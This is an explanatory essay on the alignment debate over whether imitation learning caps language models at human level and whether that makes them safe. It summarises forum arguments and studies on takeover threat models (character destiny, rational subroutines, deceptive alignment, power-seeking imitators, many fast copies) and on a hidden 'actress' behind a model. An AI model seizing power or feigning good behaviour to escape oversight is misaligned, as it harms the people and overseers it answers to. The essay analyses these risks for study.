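# Would a human-level ceiling from imitation make AI safer?

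## Does learning to predict human text stop at human level? The debate to 2023

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn first and mostly from text that people wrote. Since at least 2019, writers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want) have argued about what this implies. Some think a model that learns by copying people will end up about as capable as people, with something like their values, and will therefore be safer to build than a machine that learns by trial and error. Others think copying people sets no limit on ability. Most of the argument has taken place on the discussion site LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, often in the comments under posts.

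### Prediction, imitation and trial and error

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training a language model. The model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The training program then looks up the real next token and computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

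$$L = -\log_2 q(\text{true next token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

Suppose the text reads "The capital of Kenya is Nairobi". A model that gave "Nairobi" a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.15 bits on that word, and one that gave it 1% has a loss of 6.6 bits. The training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The result, before any further training, is a base model.

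The loss never reaches zero, because some tokens are beyond anyone's knowledge. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* uses the sentence "I went out with my friend Mr. ___". Any reader can tell that a surname comes next and no reader can tell which, so the best guess is a common one like Smith. In symbols, the average loss splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

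Here $H(p)$ is the uncertainty inherent in the text, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities $q$ are from the true ones $p$. Training can reduce only the divergence. The dispute over a human-level ceiling is about whether any divergence remains once a model predicts as well as a person could.

Imitation learning means training a model to produce what a human would produce in the same situation. Pretraining on human text is the largest example, since sampling from the model's predictions produces text that a person might have written. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, whether or not a human would do the same.

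Chess illustrates the difference. A chess program can be trained on human games, using the same loss as above with moves in place of tokens. The network learns to predict which move a person would play, so if most players blunder in some position, the blunder is the correct prediction. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by self-play instead. It started from the rules, with no human games, played against itself, and shifted towards the moves that led to wins. This process weeds out a blunder that loses games, even if every human makes it.

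### Three claims in one proposal

Early writing on imitation treated human limits as a defect. Arbital's *Against mimicry* says that one problem with having an AI copy its user is that the user may not be very good at the task, and suggests letting the AI copy a user who already has AI help. In *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), Michael Cohen saw more promise in the limits and proposed a plan that he wrote "seems pretty safe to me." He would put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them images, videos and audio, record what they type, and train a model to type the same things. Once the model was accurate enough, its makers would freeze it and run a great many copies, at much faster than human speed, to stop anyone from building a dangerous superhuman AI.

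In the post and his replies below it, Cohen relied on three separate claims, which later writers have often treated as one.

- *The ceiling exists.* Cohen offered imitation as the alternative to superhuman AI, so he took it that a copy of people stays on the human side of the line.
- *Limited ability makes AI safe.* People do plan and pursue goals, he granted, but as "weak, conservative, lazy, impact-sensitive" optimisers, and a faithful copy would be just as mild.
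- *Imitation passes on human values.* A copy might get some values slightly wrong. A copy with no regard at all for human life would be a terrible prediction of the people in the house, and training would weed it out.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. For example, a model could pass human level and keep human values, or stay below human level and have bad values. Cohen's own plan was also hard to call "limited", since he wanted enough fast copies to police the world. His critics in the thread mostly disputed his claims about safety and values. One argued that an imitator must model people in fine detail before it is safe, whereas an RL system can be dangerous with only a rough model of them, so the dangerous system will probably arrive first. Six years later, Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) answered six arguments that an advanced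 imitator could cause human extinction. The main debate over whether the ceiling exists took place in 2022 and 2023.

### The case for a ceiling, and Nardo's reply

The simple argument for a human-level ceiling is that people wrote the training text, so a model that could imitate those people perfectly would have nothing left to learn from it. Cleo Nardo, a LessWrong writer, spelled this out in a 2022 post called *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities? No.*, where "GPT-N" means any future model in OpenAI's GPT series that learns only from internet text. Nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so it isn't on the internet, and a model can predict internet text without it. The same seems true of proofs that no mathematician can find.

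Nardo replied that people typed the text, but other things in the world helped determine its content. For example, the internet holds many games between copies of Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any person. People posted those games, but to achieve low loss on them, a model has to predict Stockfish's moves, and knowing how people play is not enough. The same is true of laboratory results, because the experiment determines the number that the scientist enters.

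Nardo argued only that "humans wrote all the text" does not entail a human limit. Nardo did not claim that GPT-N will become a good chess engine, and a given network may be unable to work as one.

One could defend the ceiling by supposing that the training data is clean. In a later thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter imagined a very advanced GPT trains only on human chess games, with every engine game removed. The commenter expected it to model the psychology of Magnus Carlsen at his best, and Stockfish to still beat it easily. Another commenter answered that game records often give the result before the moves, so a user could write "White wins this game" at the top and a good enough predictor would have to produce winning play, even superhuman play. This goes too far, because a perfect predictor of human games that White won would produce the moves people make when they win,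 which are better than their average moves but much weaker than Stockfish's. For chess, with clean data, the ceiling looks fairly solid. But the internet is not clean data, and the order in which things appear on the page matters a good deal.

### Yudkowsky: predicting can be harder than writing

The best-known argument against the ceiling came in April 2023 from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet. He argues by example that the difficulty of this job plainly does not stop at the level of the smartest person who wrote any of that text.

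Text can be harder to predict than it was to write if it gives the result of the author's work before the inputs. For example, there is probably a list online in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. Whoever made the list only had to choose the primes and multiply them, but a model predicting the primes from the product has to factor it, which no known method can do on ordinary computers if the primes are large enough. Similarly, a hash function turns a piece of text into a short scrambled code, and is designed to be quick to compute but infeasible to reverse. Anyone can compute a word's code and post the code followed by the word, but a model would have to break the function to predict the word from the code.

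The results section of a scientific paper is a less artificial case. The researchers wrote down what happened after running the experiment, but a model that predicts the section has to foresee the result. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a mid-2026 piece in the newsletter AGI Friday, gives a more everyday example, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors write case histories of a disease that none of them understands, noting, for instance, that a bat farmer comes in with a cough and later spikes a fever. The doctors only record what they see, but a model can get steadily better at predicting "spikes a fever" only by building something like a theory of the disease. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reports that language models averaged 81.4% on a task of this kind, against 63.4% for human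 experts.

In his last group of examples, Yudkowsky argues that it takes a lot of skill to give a high probability to the exact mistake a particular person is about to make, even though making the mistake takes none. He compares the predictor to an actress who can play a bungler without being one. He also points out that people spend hours or days polishing a paragraph, while a model must predict each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers.

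Yudkowsky himself says that GPT "obviously" will not factor large numbers. So nobody expects a model to succeed on the examples that most clearly show that the training task has no human limit.

### A type error?

Most objections were to a sentence near the end of the post, where Yudkowsky calls it "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's training task is harder than being an actual human. One commenter called this a type error, a ranking of two different kinds of thing, because a task has no definite difficulty until someone specifies how well it must be done. No human could "predict internet text almost perfectly", but nor could any human "predict everything your eyes will see almost perfectly", and predicting the senses is a good part of what brains do. The physicists who found the Higgs boson, for example, had to predict how enormous numbers of particle collisions would affect their detectors.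 The commenter argued that the two tasks are about equally hard if there is no limit on performance. With realistic limits, neither task ranks as harder, since GPT-4 would fail at being a person and a person would fail at predicting text as well as GPT-4 does. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) later compared the two kinds of predictor in the same way to argue that the label "predictor" tells us little about what either can do.

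A different commenter described a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in theory the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program trained on the game could win a third of the time by playing at random, so that win rate would not show any impressive ability.

Yudkowsky replied that the objectors had read him as making a larger claim than he was. He was rejecting only the argument that models trained just to imitate human text cannot get smarter than the text. He agreed that perfect text prediction is not harder in principle than perfect performance of the tasks humans evolved for, and denied having said it was. He later endorsed an even more modest paraphrase, that text prediction is harder than being a human only in the sense that human skill at it leaves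 room for improvement. The same is true of chess and of computing digits of pi.

The critic had accepted from the start that prediction does not cap out at human level, but he disputed whether this argument established it. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* explained the point both sides accepted in terms of the loss. When a model has human-like abilities, some of the small changes that would lower its loss further are improvements beyond human ability, so training still pushes in that direction.

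The examples do prove this much, which is enough to refute the simple argument for a ceiling, but they don't prove that a real model will surpass human level. The network may be too small for the computation, or the data too sparse to reveal the pattern. Easier gains elsewhere in the text may also use up the network's capacity first. The critic gave the example of the lottery, where some people are motivated to try to predict the winning numbers, but their motivation is not evidence that they can.

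### Superhuman at the training task

By then, researchers had already measured how models compared with people at prediction itself. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) paid 60 people $30 an hour to play a guessing game. Some worked at or advised Redwood Research, the AI safety lab that ran the study, and the rest came from a Facebook group. A website showed each player a random passage from a large collection of web pages, one token at a time, and the player guessed each token before seeing it.

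The players averaged 29% over 18,530 guesses. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020, scored 56% on the same data, and a model with about a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters beat every player. Practice made little difference. Seven people guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took roughly five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. The format explains part of the gap, because the gap was considerably smaller on tokens that were whole words. Shlegeris and colleagues could not tell whether this was because players struggled with odd word fragments or because the filter removed rare names, which models predict well.

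Picking the likeliest token is not quite what models train for, so the researchers tried to measure the full loss as well. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. People can, however, say how much likelier one token is than another, and a person's probabilities must add up to 1. It follows that the probability $h(y)$ a person gives to the true token $y$ is

$$h(y) = \Big(\sum_x \frac{h(x)}{h(y)}\Big)^{-1}$$

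where the sum runs over every token $x$ in the vocabulary. To avoid asking 50,000 questions per passage, the researchers drew likely alternatives from GPT-2 small, a weak model of 2019, and weighted the answers to correct for that choice. They collected 1,640 comparisons. The players came out with a higher perplexity than GPT-2 small (perplexity is $2^L$, roughly the number of equally likely tokens between which a predictor hesitates). This is softer evidence than the guessing game. Some players found the scoring confusing, and people who are bad at stating probabilities will look bad at language whether they are or not.

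Critics on the forums also called the contest unfair, since the models had trained on vastly more text than any person reads. That is right as a point about learning efficiency, but the models were already past human level at predicting text, the only task in pretraining.

The models were nowhere near human level at work. GPT-2, for example, could not write a coherent page. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to assign the right probabilities to all the plausible ones, and uses capacity on details that no reader would notice. The loss also weights every token equally. One forum commenter gave the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", where a person cares about which country comes next, but predicting "capital" after "the" counts just as much toward the loss. A model can therefore beat humans on thousands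 of unimportant tokens and still do worse on the few that the reasoning depends on. So the experiment refutes a human-level ceiling on prediction, but leaves open whether there is one on anything a person would pay for.

### Which human?

"Human level" is ambiguous, and Tom Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, did the most to clarify the term. On his weakest definition, an AI is superhuman if its error is smaller than the average person's. Stronger definitions require it to beat the average of everyone's answers, or the best single person. The strongest requires it to beat whoever is best on each question.

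An imitator can reach all but the strongest without deep inference. Part of the gain comes from averaging out noise. If the truth is 10 and two people guess 8 and 14, their squared errors are 4 and 16, but the average of their guesses is 11, with a squared error of only 1. A model that settles on a consensus answer gets this benefit automatically, though one that samples from its full range of predictions puts the noise back in. The rest comes from specialisation. People tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer sounds like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on bugs, a range of expertise that no single person has.

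To beat the best person on every question, a model has to combine what different people know into an answer none of them had, spot a pattern they missed, or use knowledge that people apply but can't state. In 2023 Cunningham found no clear case of a question that a language model could answer and no human could, but he described how a model might have such knowledge without showing it. Suppose a model trained on old astronomical records had learned a cycle that no astronomer knew about. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, it would give the same wrong answer as an astronomer of the time. But it might correctly complete a log entry that begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". On this view, a base model can seem limited to human level because people ask it questions as they would ask a person.

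Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, also denied that human performance is an upper bound, and cited the next-token experiment. He argued that models see far more text than any human does, and that developers often train them further with RL, which he compared to the methods behind superhuman Go programs. The second reason is not about prediction, so a defender of the ceiling could accept it and conclude that developers should leave RL out.

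### A weaker push

*Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI* (2023), posted to LessWrong twelve days after Yudkowsky's piece, took nearly that position. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental tasks people can.) The post concedes that language models could in theory pass human level, but argues that prediction pushes them towards that point much less strongly than RL does. It cites the chess comparison, in which models trained to predict human moves end up weaker than models trained simply to win. Human level has no special significance for AlphaZero, whereas a language model's abilities stay tied to people's even if they eventually exceed them.

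Yudkowsky's examples don't refute this, because they show that the push exists but not how strong it is. The way the loss works also gives some reason to believe it. Below human level, almost any gain in understanding helps predict a lot of ordinary text, while above it the gains come from rarer text, such as experimental results and engine games, where each token has no more weight in the loss than a comma. But the post goes too far in claiming that a language model has no reason whatsoever to learn a fact that no human has ever known and that has no bearing on how humans think. The doctors with their unexplained disease are a counterexample, because the cause of the fever affects what they write down even though none of them knows it. The facts a predictor has no reason to learn are the smaller set that leave no trace in the text.

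*Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI* recommended building on models about as strong as GPT-4 by linking many calls to them into longer chains of reasoning in plain English that people could read and check. The practice it singled out as particularly dangerous was training models on tasks that require planning ahead and reward long-term consequences. This advice depended on developers staying with prediction, but they were already moving to other training methods. A reviewer looking back at the debate called the question of what a model could do if trained only on human text "academic in 2024", because developers were by then also using synthetic data and RL from human feedback.

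## Would a human-level imitator be safe? The arguments of 2024 and 2025

An April 2024 post on LessWrong described language models as less frightening than the kind of AI that people had worried about in 2017. The author had two hopes. The first was that developers would run out of human text. A self-play program like AlphaZero can keep training as long as it has computing power, but a language model needs text that people have written. If developers were already using about 5% of the usable public text, as the author supposed, they could work hard and get a dataset 20 times larger, but not 1,000 times larger. Having models write more text seemed unlikely to help much, since it would repeat their blind spots. The second hope was that a mind trained entirely by playing human roles is less threatening than one that learned to score points. The author still called language models alien minds,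 and was more worried about AI overall than five years earlier.

Commenters mostly disputed the first hope. They said developers could train on the same text several times or use RL, which needs gradable tasks but no new text. One added that RL would also undermine the second hope, because a model that learned mostly by RL would no longer play human roles. The author replied that, as far as outsiders could tell, RL was a small final step in training.

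### Cohen and Hutter's case

In their November 2025 paper in AI Magazine, Cohen and Hutter rely on the second hope and leave out RL, considering a very advanced system that learns only to imitate people. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who gained it would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would be a terrible imitation on both counts, and training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from a person. So anyone who predicts that outcome needs a rigorous argument. Cohen and Hutter searched for one and found six candidates, in sources including blog posts, a tweet and a short story.

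They trace one of these to a 2019 post by the AI researcher David Krueger. Learning methods tend to favor simple explanations, and "do X as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "do X the way a person would". An imitator trained on very skilled human work might therefore learn the simpler rule. If someone later asked for similar work, it would do X as well as possible, which for nearly any X means first taking control of the world and then devoting everything to X.

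Cohen and Hutter answer that the imitator has to explain all of its data, and most of what people do is plainly not optimal. The rule would have to be to act like a person except in a few special contexts, and to act optimally in those, which is clumsy. It doesn't fit even those contexts. People spend hours on the wording of a paper, but nobody has ever taken over the world to make sure the paper came out well. An AI smart enough to do that should be able to tell the difference between what people do and what would be optimal.

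The point about clumsiness is weak for real language models. The internet includes Stockfish's chess games as well as people's, so a good predictor of the internet has to play like a person in most contexts and like an engine in some. The other point is stronger, because Stockfish's skill is limited to chess and the training text contains no record of a player taking over the world to make sure of winning a game.

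The "character destiny" argument comes from a 2022 story by the writer Gwern Branwen, who thought the scenario plausible enough to discuss but not likely. An imitator infers from its own recent output that it is in the middle of a story about the birth of a superintelligence. It then predicts that the AI in the story takes over and kills everyone, so it does the same.

Cohen and Hutter think an imitator would not form this belief on its own, because "people on Earth wrote this" is true and explains its data better. Somebody could deliberately induce the belief with a suitable opening, but the imitator would then be copying a human author. Human authors don't know how to take over the world, so the world would be fine even if one of them typed such a story into a document while a live internet terminal carried out whatever the main character did.

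This reply depends on the human-level ceiling, although the paper presents its case as one about imitation in general. It works only if the model knows no more about conquest than the author it imitates, and Yudkowsky's argument about prediction casts doubt on that. The reply also addresses only extinction, not smaller harms. For example, a novelist with a background in computer security could easily write a scene that includes working attack commands.

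The "rational subroutine" argument comes from Yudkowsky. He argues that if a model can simulate a person working out how to reach a goal, that ability exists somewhere inside the model. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction, the component with this ability then works out that the best way to reach its goals is to gain control over people, and it does so.

Their first objection is that human planning is a bit lazy but usually good enough, and a model needs only that kind of planning to predict humans. Their second, more basic objection is that a model can imitate a person without a planning component that can carry out its own plans. A planning component needs a goal, a list of available actions and some account of what each action does. Suppose the goal is to get computers manufactured, and the actions are keystrokes that send emails and move money. The component outputs a list of keystrokes,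 but no computers get made until something sends the emails. A plan could carry itself out only if the available actions were changes to the memory of the machine the component runs on, and imitating a person doesn't require planning over those actions.

That seems right for a bare predictor. But developers now deliberately connect models to email and bank accounts so that the models can carry out plans. An imitator connected this way carries out the plan that the imitated person would have made, so its safety depends heavily on who that person is.

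The other three arguments that Cohen and Hutter dispute, which they call the attention director, Cartesian demon and deceptive alignment arguments, all involve some other goal-directed mind taking control of the imitator's output. They conclude that regulators should restrict AI that plans over the long term, which they do consider an extinction risk, and should not delay that effort by adding burdensome rules for imitators.

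### Unable or unwilling?

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed with the paper's title but not with its main argument. He pointed out that nobody has ever been able to control all of humanity, so history contains no evidence of what a person, or an imitator of people, would do with that much power. He thought some people would certainly use it to subjugate everyone else.

Another forum member defended the paper. He wrote that a random person given $10 million would not take big risks to turn it into $10 trillion. They would put it in index funds, because more money would add little to their happiness or their family's. He argued that a good imitator would have the same lack of interest and would stop gathering power long before it became a threat. He added that people tend to gain power gradually, and that there would be many imitators to keep one another in check.

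The critic accepted that an imitator would probably avoid very large gambles, but thought plenty of people would take the $10 trillion without anyone's consent if they could get away with it. He would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would do so, and very surprised if fewer than 1% would.

The share matters more than either of them said, because a language model learns from everyone who writes, rather than imitating one average person. If one person in a hundred would seize power in some situation, an accurate imitator would do so in about one of every hundred runs of that situation, and a popular model runs many millions of times a day. Better imitation doesn't solve this problem, since even a perfect imitator of humanity would sometimes act like the people who would seize power.

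The other half of Cohen and Hutter's argument held up better in the exchange. Both men were fairly confident that most people would not want humanity to die out, even if they ruled it. Pure imitation therefore seems to protect better against extinction than against tyranny, and the paper's title claims only safety from extinction.

The critic instead thought imitators would be safe because they would be too weak to do much damage. He did not find this very comforting. He wrote that one can make any AI safe by limiting what it can do, and that relying on weakness alone seemed to him an unsound strategy in the long run.

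### The actress and her part

Both sides of that exchange assumed that an imitator in a new situation would keep doing what a person would do. Yudkowsky has often denied this by comparing the model to an actress. On his view, a model does not become kind by producing a kind person's words, just as an actress does not become drunk by playing a drunk. The model need not think as humans do at all.

Zack M. Davis, a LessWrong writer, examined the comparison in two fictional dialogues between Doomimir, a pessimist who argues much as Yudkowsky does, and Simplicia, an optimist. In *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023), Doomimir imagines people capturing an alien and forcing her to act in a play. If she is intelligent, she can learn the lines and the dances, but her performance is little evidence of what would happen if somebody made her far more intelligent. In the sequel, *And All the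 Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), he argues that a model predicting the conversation in a bar needs all the drinkers' knowledge as well as its own, and that being drunk would only make the task harder.

Simplicia replies that the same reasoning would show that a model can predict the answers to sums without being able to add. She has in mind an experiment in which researchers trained a small network on clock-face addition, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, and showed it only some of the possible sums. When they looked inside the network, they found that it had arranged the numbers in a circle and was adding them roughly as one counts forward around a clock, which gave the right answers to sums it had never seen. So training on examples can, at least sometimes, produce the real thing. Doomimir says that addition is a special case because there is nothing to it besides the knowledge, whereas a person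 can know all about niceness without being nice.

Simplicia's better answer is that safety requires only nice behaviour. An actress playing a drunk doesn't need to be drunk as long as she stays in character, and image generators can do a commissioned artist's job without working like human artists on the inside. Safety then depends on whether the behaviour holds up in situations that training did not cover, and she and Doomimir interpret the same evidence on this differently. In one well-known case, a program was trained to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. When researchers moved the coin, the program still ran to the right-hand end. Simplicia finds this unsurprising given the training, and notes that moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixes it. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted that particular failure, as people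 will have to do once a failure can kill them. He also doubts that good behaviour in tests proves much, since a con man may repay a $5 loan just so that you will lend him more.

In a follow-up, *The Standard Analogy* (2024), Davis has Simplicia cite some evidence that these systems are less alien internally than the comparison suggests. For example, image classifiers that have learned to resist trick images tend to be fooled only by those that also affect human perception. This result is about perception, so it provides little evidence about motives.

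The weakest part of the comparison is the actress. She has a life and aims of her own before she gets the part, but a network starts as random numbers, and training builds whatever is in it. A commenter on *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* objected that the metaphor imagines a little agent inside GPT-4 whose goals differ from those of its characters. *Why do we assume there is a "real" shoggoth behind the LLM?* (2023) likewise questions whether there is any single coherent entity behind the masks. (The shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, is a common image on forums for the alien mind that a chatbot's friendly manner supposedly hides.) Simplicia says much the same when Doomimir claims that the model of a nice person would not end up in control of the whole AI. She replies that a language model is itself the model of people, not an agent that has one.

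Doomimir replies, "For now." He expects further training to push towards consequentialism, which here means choosing actions by searching for those that bring about a desired outcome. He may be right, but his prediction is about RL and much stronger systems. For a model that only imitates, the comparison shows that a hidden motive is possible but gives no reason to expect one. One forum writer thought the inner actress probably doesn't exist but still rated the risk of catastrophe as high, because the mask itself will one day be able to plan, and making sure the mask is good is already hard.

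### Human-level and still dangerous

Suppose the ceiling is real and the model is a good imitation of people. Roger Dearnaley, another LessWrong writer, describes the result in *A "Bitter Lesson" Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* (2024) as AI that is "roughly as well/badly-aligned as humans". The training text is full of prejudice, deception, power-seeking and crime, and a model learns these too. It also learns gluttony and lust, though they have little practical use for it. Dearnaley expects that, like people generally, such a model would cooperate when everybody can gain, and act selfishly when one party's gain is another's loss and they won't interact again.

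He thinks society could probably cope with this. Laws, wages and police already keep human selfishness within bounds, and the police would have a decent chance of catching an AI criminal with only human ability. Dearnaley would still prefer the model to imitate characters with better values than humans have. He proposes training it on artificial text in which people behave as badly as they really do, but AI characters, whose words appear between special tags, always act for the good of all humanity. A dataset with only saintly characters would not work, he says, because the model would then learn nothing about the real humans it was supposed to help.

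The comparison with a human criminal assumes one criminal working at human speed. Software is easy to copy, and it can run fast. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) estimates that the computers needed to train a human-level language model could afterwards run about a million copies of it at once. One commenter on the April 2024 post put the speed of language models at about 100 times that of human thought. At that speed, 10,000 copies do a million person-years of work every year:

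$$10{,}000 \text{ copies} \times 100 \text{ years of thought per year} = 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ person-years per year}$$

A different forum commenter imagined 100,000 copies at ten times human speed, which comes to the same total. But each of these copies does only a decade of thinking in a year, while each of the faster copies in the other case does a century. Adding more copies doesn't make up for that difference if each step of the work depends on the one before.

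In one month of *AI 2027*, a scenario for the near future of AI, 330,000 AIs do research at 57 times human speed, which amounts to nearly 1.6 million person-years of work. In a discussion among readers, someone pointed out that this many AIs might get no more done than 100 working 50 times faster still, in which case the month's output would be worth about 24,000 person-years. The AIs would also have only one month's worth of computing power for their experiments, however fast they thought. These AIs are better than human researchers, but both limits would apply to human-level copies too.

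It is also uncertain whether the copies could work together. A commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* said that he sometimes can't understand in the morning the code he wrote the night before, and he expected copies of a model to have the same trouble with one another's work. He thought a billion copies would change the world but would not form a single coherent superintelligence. *The IABIED statement is not literally true* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues instead that billions of copies at 100 times human speed would probably soon surpass humanity in economic, scientific and military ability. It considers one human-level AI at human speed safe to study, because such an AI is about as smart as the author's friends, who could not take over the world or even get past a large company's security.

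A collective of imitators could be dangerous without being coherent, because a million person-years of work a year would be a large force even if much of it were ineffective. Cohen's 2019 plan to police the world with fast copies depended on that force, and copies that could do that could also do a good deal of harm. The argument that imitators are safe because they are weak therefore applies only to a single copy, since many copies together can do more than the ceiling on each one allows.

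The last danger is that human-level AI may build something stronger. A commenter on *The Dissolution of AI Safety* (2024) compared language models with uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. An upload would imitate a person better than any language model and would start with human values, but the commenter still thought uploads would be dangerous. Their values could drift extremely fast, with nothing reliable to keep the changes sane. They might well develop superintelligence even if it was bad for them, which is roughly what people are already doing at human speed.

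Dearnaley also expects human-level AI to help build its successor. He says that learning to predict people with IQs between 50 and 150 does not teach a model to act like someone with an IQ of 1,000, so going further may be difficult, but a great deal of AI labour will probably make it possible. Once AI surpasses humans, he argues, being as well aligned as a human is no longer enough. His evidence is the history of autocracy. Many individuals have held nearly unchecked power, and it has almost always gone badly for everyone except the autocrat and close relatives. Under Stalin and Pol Pot, it led to mass death.

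Human-level imitators could work on making their successors safe. One forum critic accepted that such an AI might be mostly harmless but still did not want anyone to build it, because it would be equally available to people working on safe superintelligence and people working on dangerous superintelligence. It would help only if it were better at alignment research than at making AI more capable.

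## How models went beyond their human data, 2024 to 2026

By 2024 researchers could test the ceiling directly by training a model only on the work of people whose skill they had measured. Chess suits this well because every regular player on a large chess site has a rating. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, started from about a billion games on Lichess. They trained one small network on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. Each network learned to predict the next character in games written out as text, without being given the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings.

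The networks then played 300 games each against Stockfish, set to three different strengths. The first two reached ratings of around 1500, well above anyone whose games they had learned from, but the third did not surpass the players it had learned from.

### A vote among the teachers

The gain depended on how the researchers turned predictions into moves. A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest option. If the model predicts that people play a move with probability $p$, it plays that move with a probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$:

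$$q(\text{move}) = \frac{p(\text{move})^{1/T}}{\sum_{m} p(m)^{1/T}}$$

Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, and the rest split evenly among three mistakes, at 20% each. At temperature $T = 1$, the model copies people exactly and finds the best move 40% of the time. At $T = 0.5$, each probability is squared before rescaling, and the best move comes up 57% of the time. At $T = 0.1$, it comes up 99.7% of the time. Lowering the temperature makes the model favor the most common choice among the people it learned from, which here is the best move even though most of them missed it.

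Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple setting where every teacher is equally likely to face each position, a perfect imitator needs something like this vote to outperform its best teacher. At $T = 1$ its play is the average of its teachers' play, which can't be better than the best teacher's. In the chess games, a temperature close to zero raised the chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position on average, and most of that gain came from a few positions where the improvement was much larger.

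Voting backfires when the most common human move is wrong. Suppose 40% of players make a tempting but wrong capture, 30% find the best move, and 15% make each of two other mistakes. At $T = 0.1$ the model finds the best move only about 5% of the time, compared with 30% for the players it learned from. This may be why the third network failed. The researchers found less variety in the moves of its training games. They suggested that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes alone don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. They also warned that a model's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it can find solutions no human expert could.

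Cunningham had suggested that an imitator might go beyond its human data by combining what different people know. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world, each knowing only one area of it. Some test questions needed two facts that no single expert had, as if one expert knew who a country's president was and another knew where that person was born. The trained model answered 34% of these correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. So a pure imitator can answer questions that none of its sources could, which meets the most demanding of Cunningham's senses of "superhuman". But these questions combined only two facts, and the model's training included up to 80,000 similar chains. The experiment did not test whether a model can discover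 a skill that none of the experts had.

### How much of the ability comes from imitation?

The models that most people use have also had a lot of RL. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who expects future AI to learn in a more brain-like way, roughly estimated how much this matters. He imagined asking a model for a difficult mathematical proof and guessed its chance of success after each stage of training. RL from feedback rewards answers that people or other models rate highly. RL from verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and code. The last column converts his guesses into bits, where one bit is a doubling of the probability.

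| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | $10^{-50}$ | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| After RL from feedback | 1% | 3 |
| After RLVR | 30% | 5 |

On these numbers, pretraining accounts for 95% of the improvement. Byrnes concluded that language models get nearly all their ability from imitation, and that later training mostly favours some of their existing behaviours over others. He added that this could stop being true if developers scaled up RLVR enough.

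The share of bits that RL or search must supply depends heavily on the problem. Suppose a theorem is so far from anything in the human data that pretraining raises the chance of success only to $10^{-12}$. RL or search must then supply about 38 bits to reach 30%, nearly a quarter of the total. Those bits are also much harder to get, because RLVR can strengthen a success only after the model has produced one. That takes about a thousand attempts when the chance of success is 0.1%, and about a trillion when it is $10^{-12}$.

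Breaking the proof into steps reduces the number of attempts needed. If there are four steps, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and a program can check each one separately, the model needs only about 4,000 attempts. A training stage that supplies few of the bits can therefore still be the one that takes a model past human ability. The 95% is also a little misleading as a measure of mathematical talent, because many of the 156 bits go toward learning to write sentences and formulas at all.

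### Does RL teach anything new?

Experiments on real models at first seemed to support Byrnes. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR. They gave each model $k$ attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, a measure called pass@k. The RL-trained models were clearly better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher at 128 attempts than its RL-trained version.

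Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read the base model's working for the 25 hardest school-level problems it had solved and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24. RL seemed to make the model more reliable at finding common solutions but less likely to find rarer ones. In one training run, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

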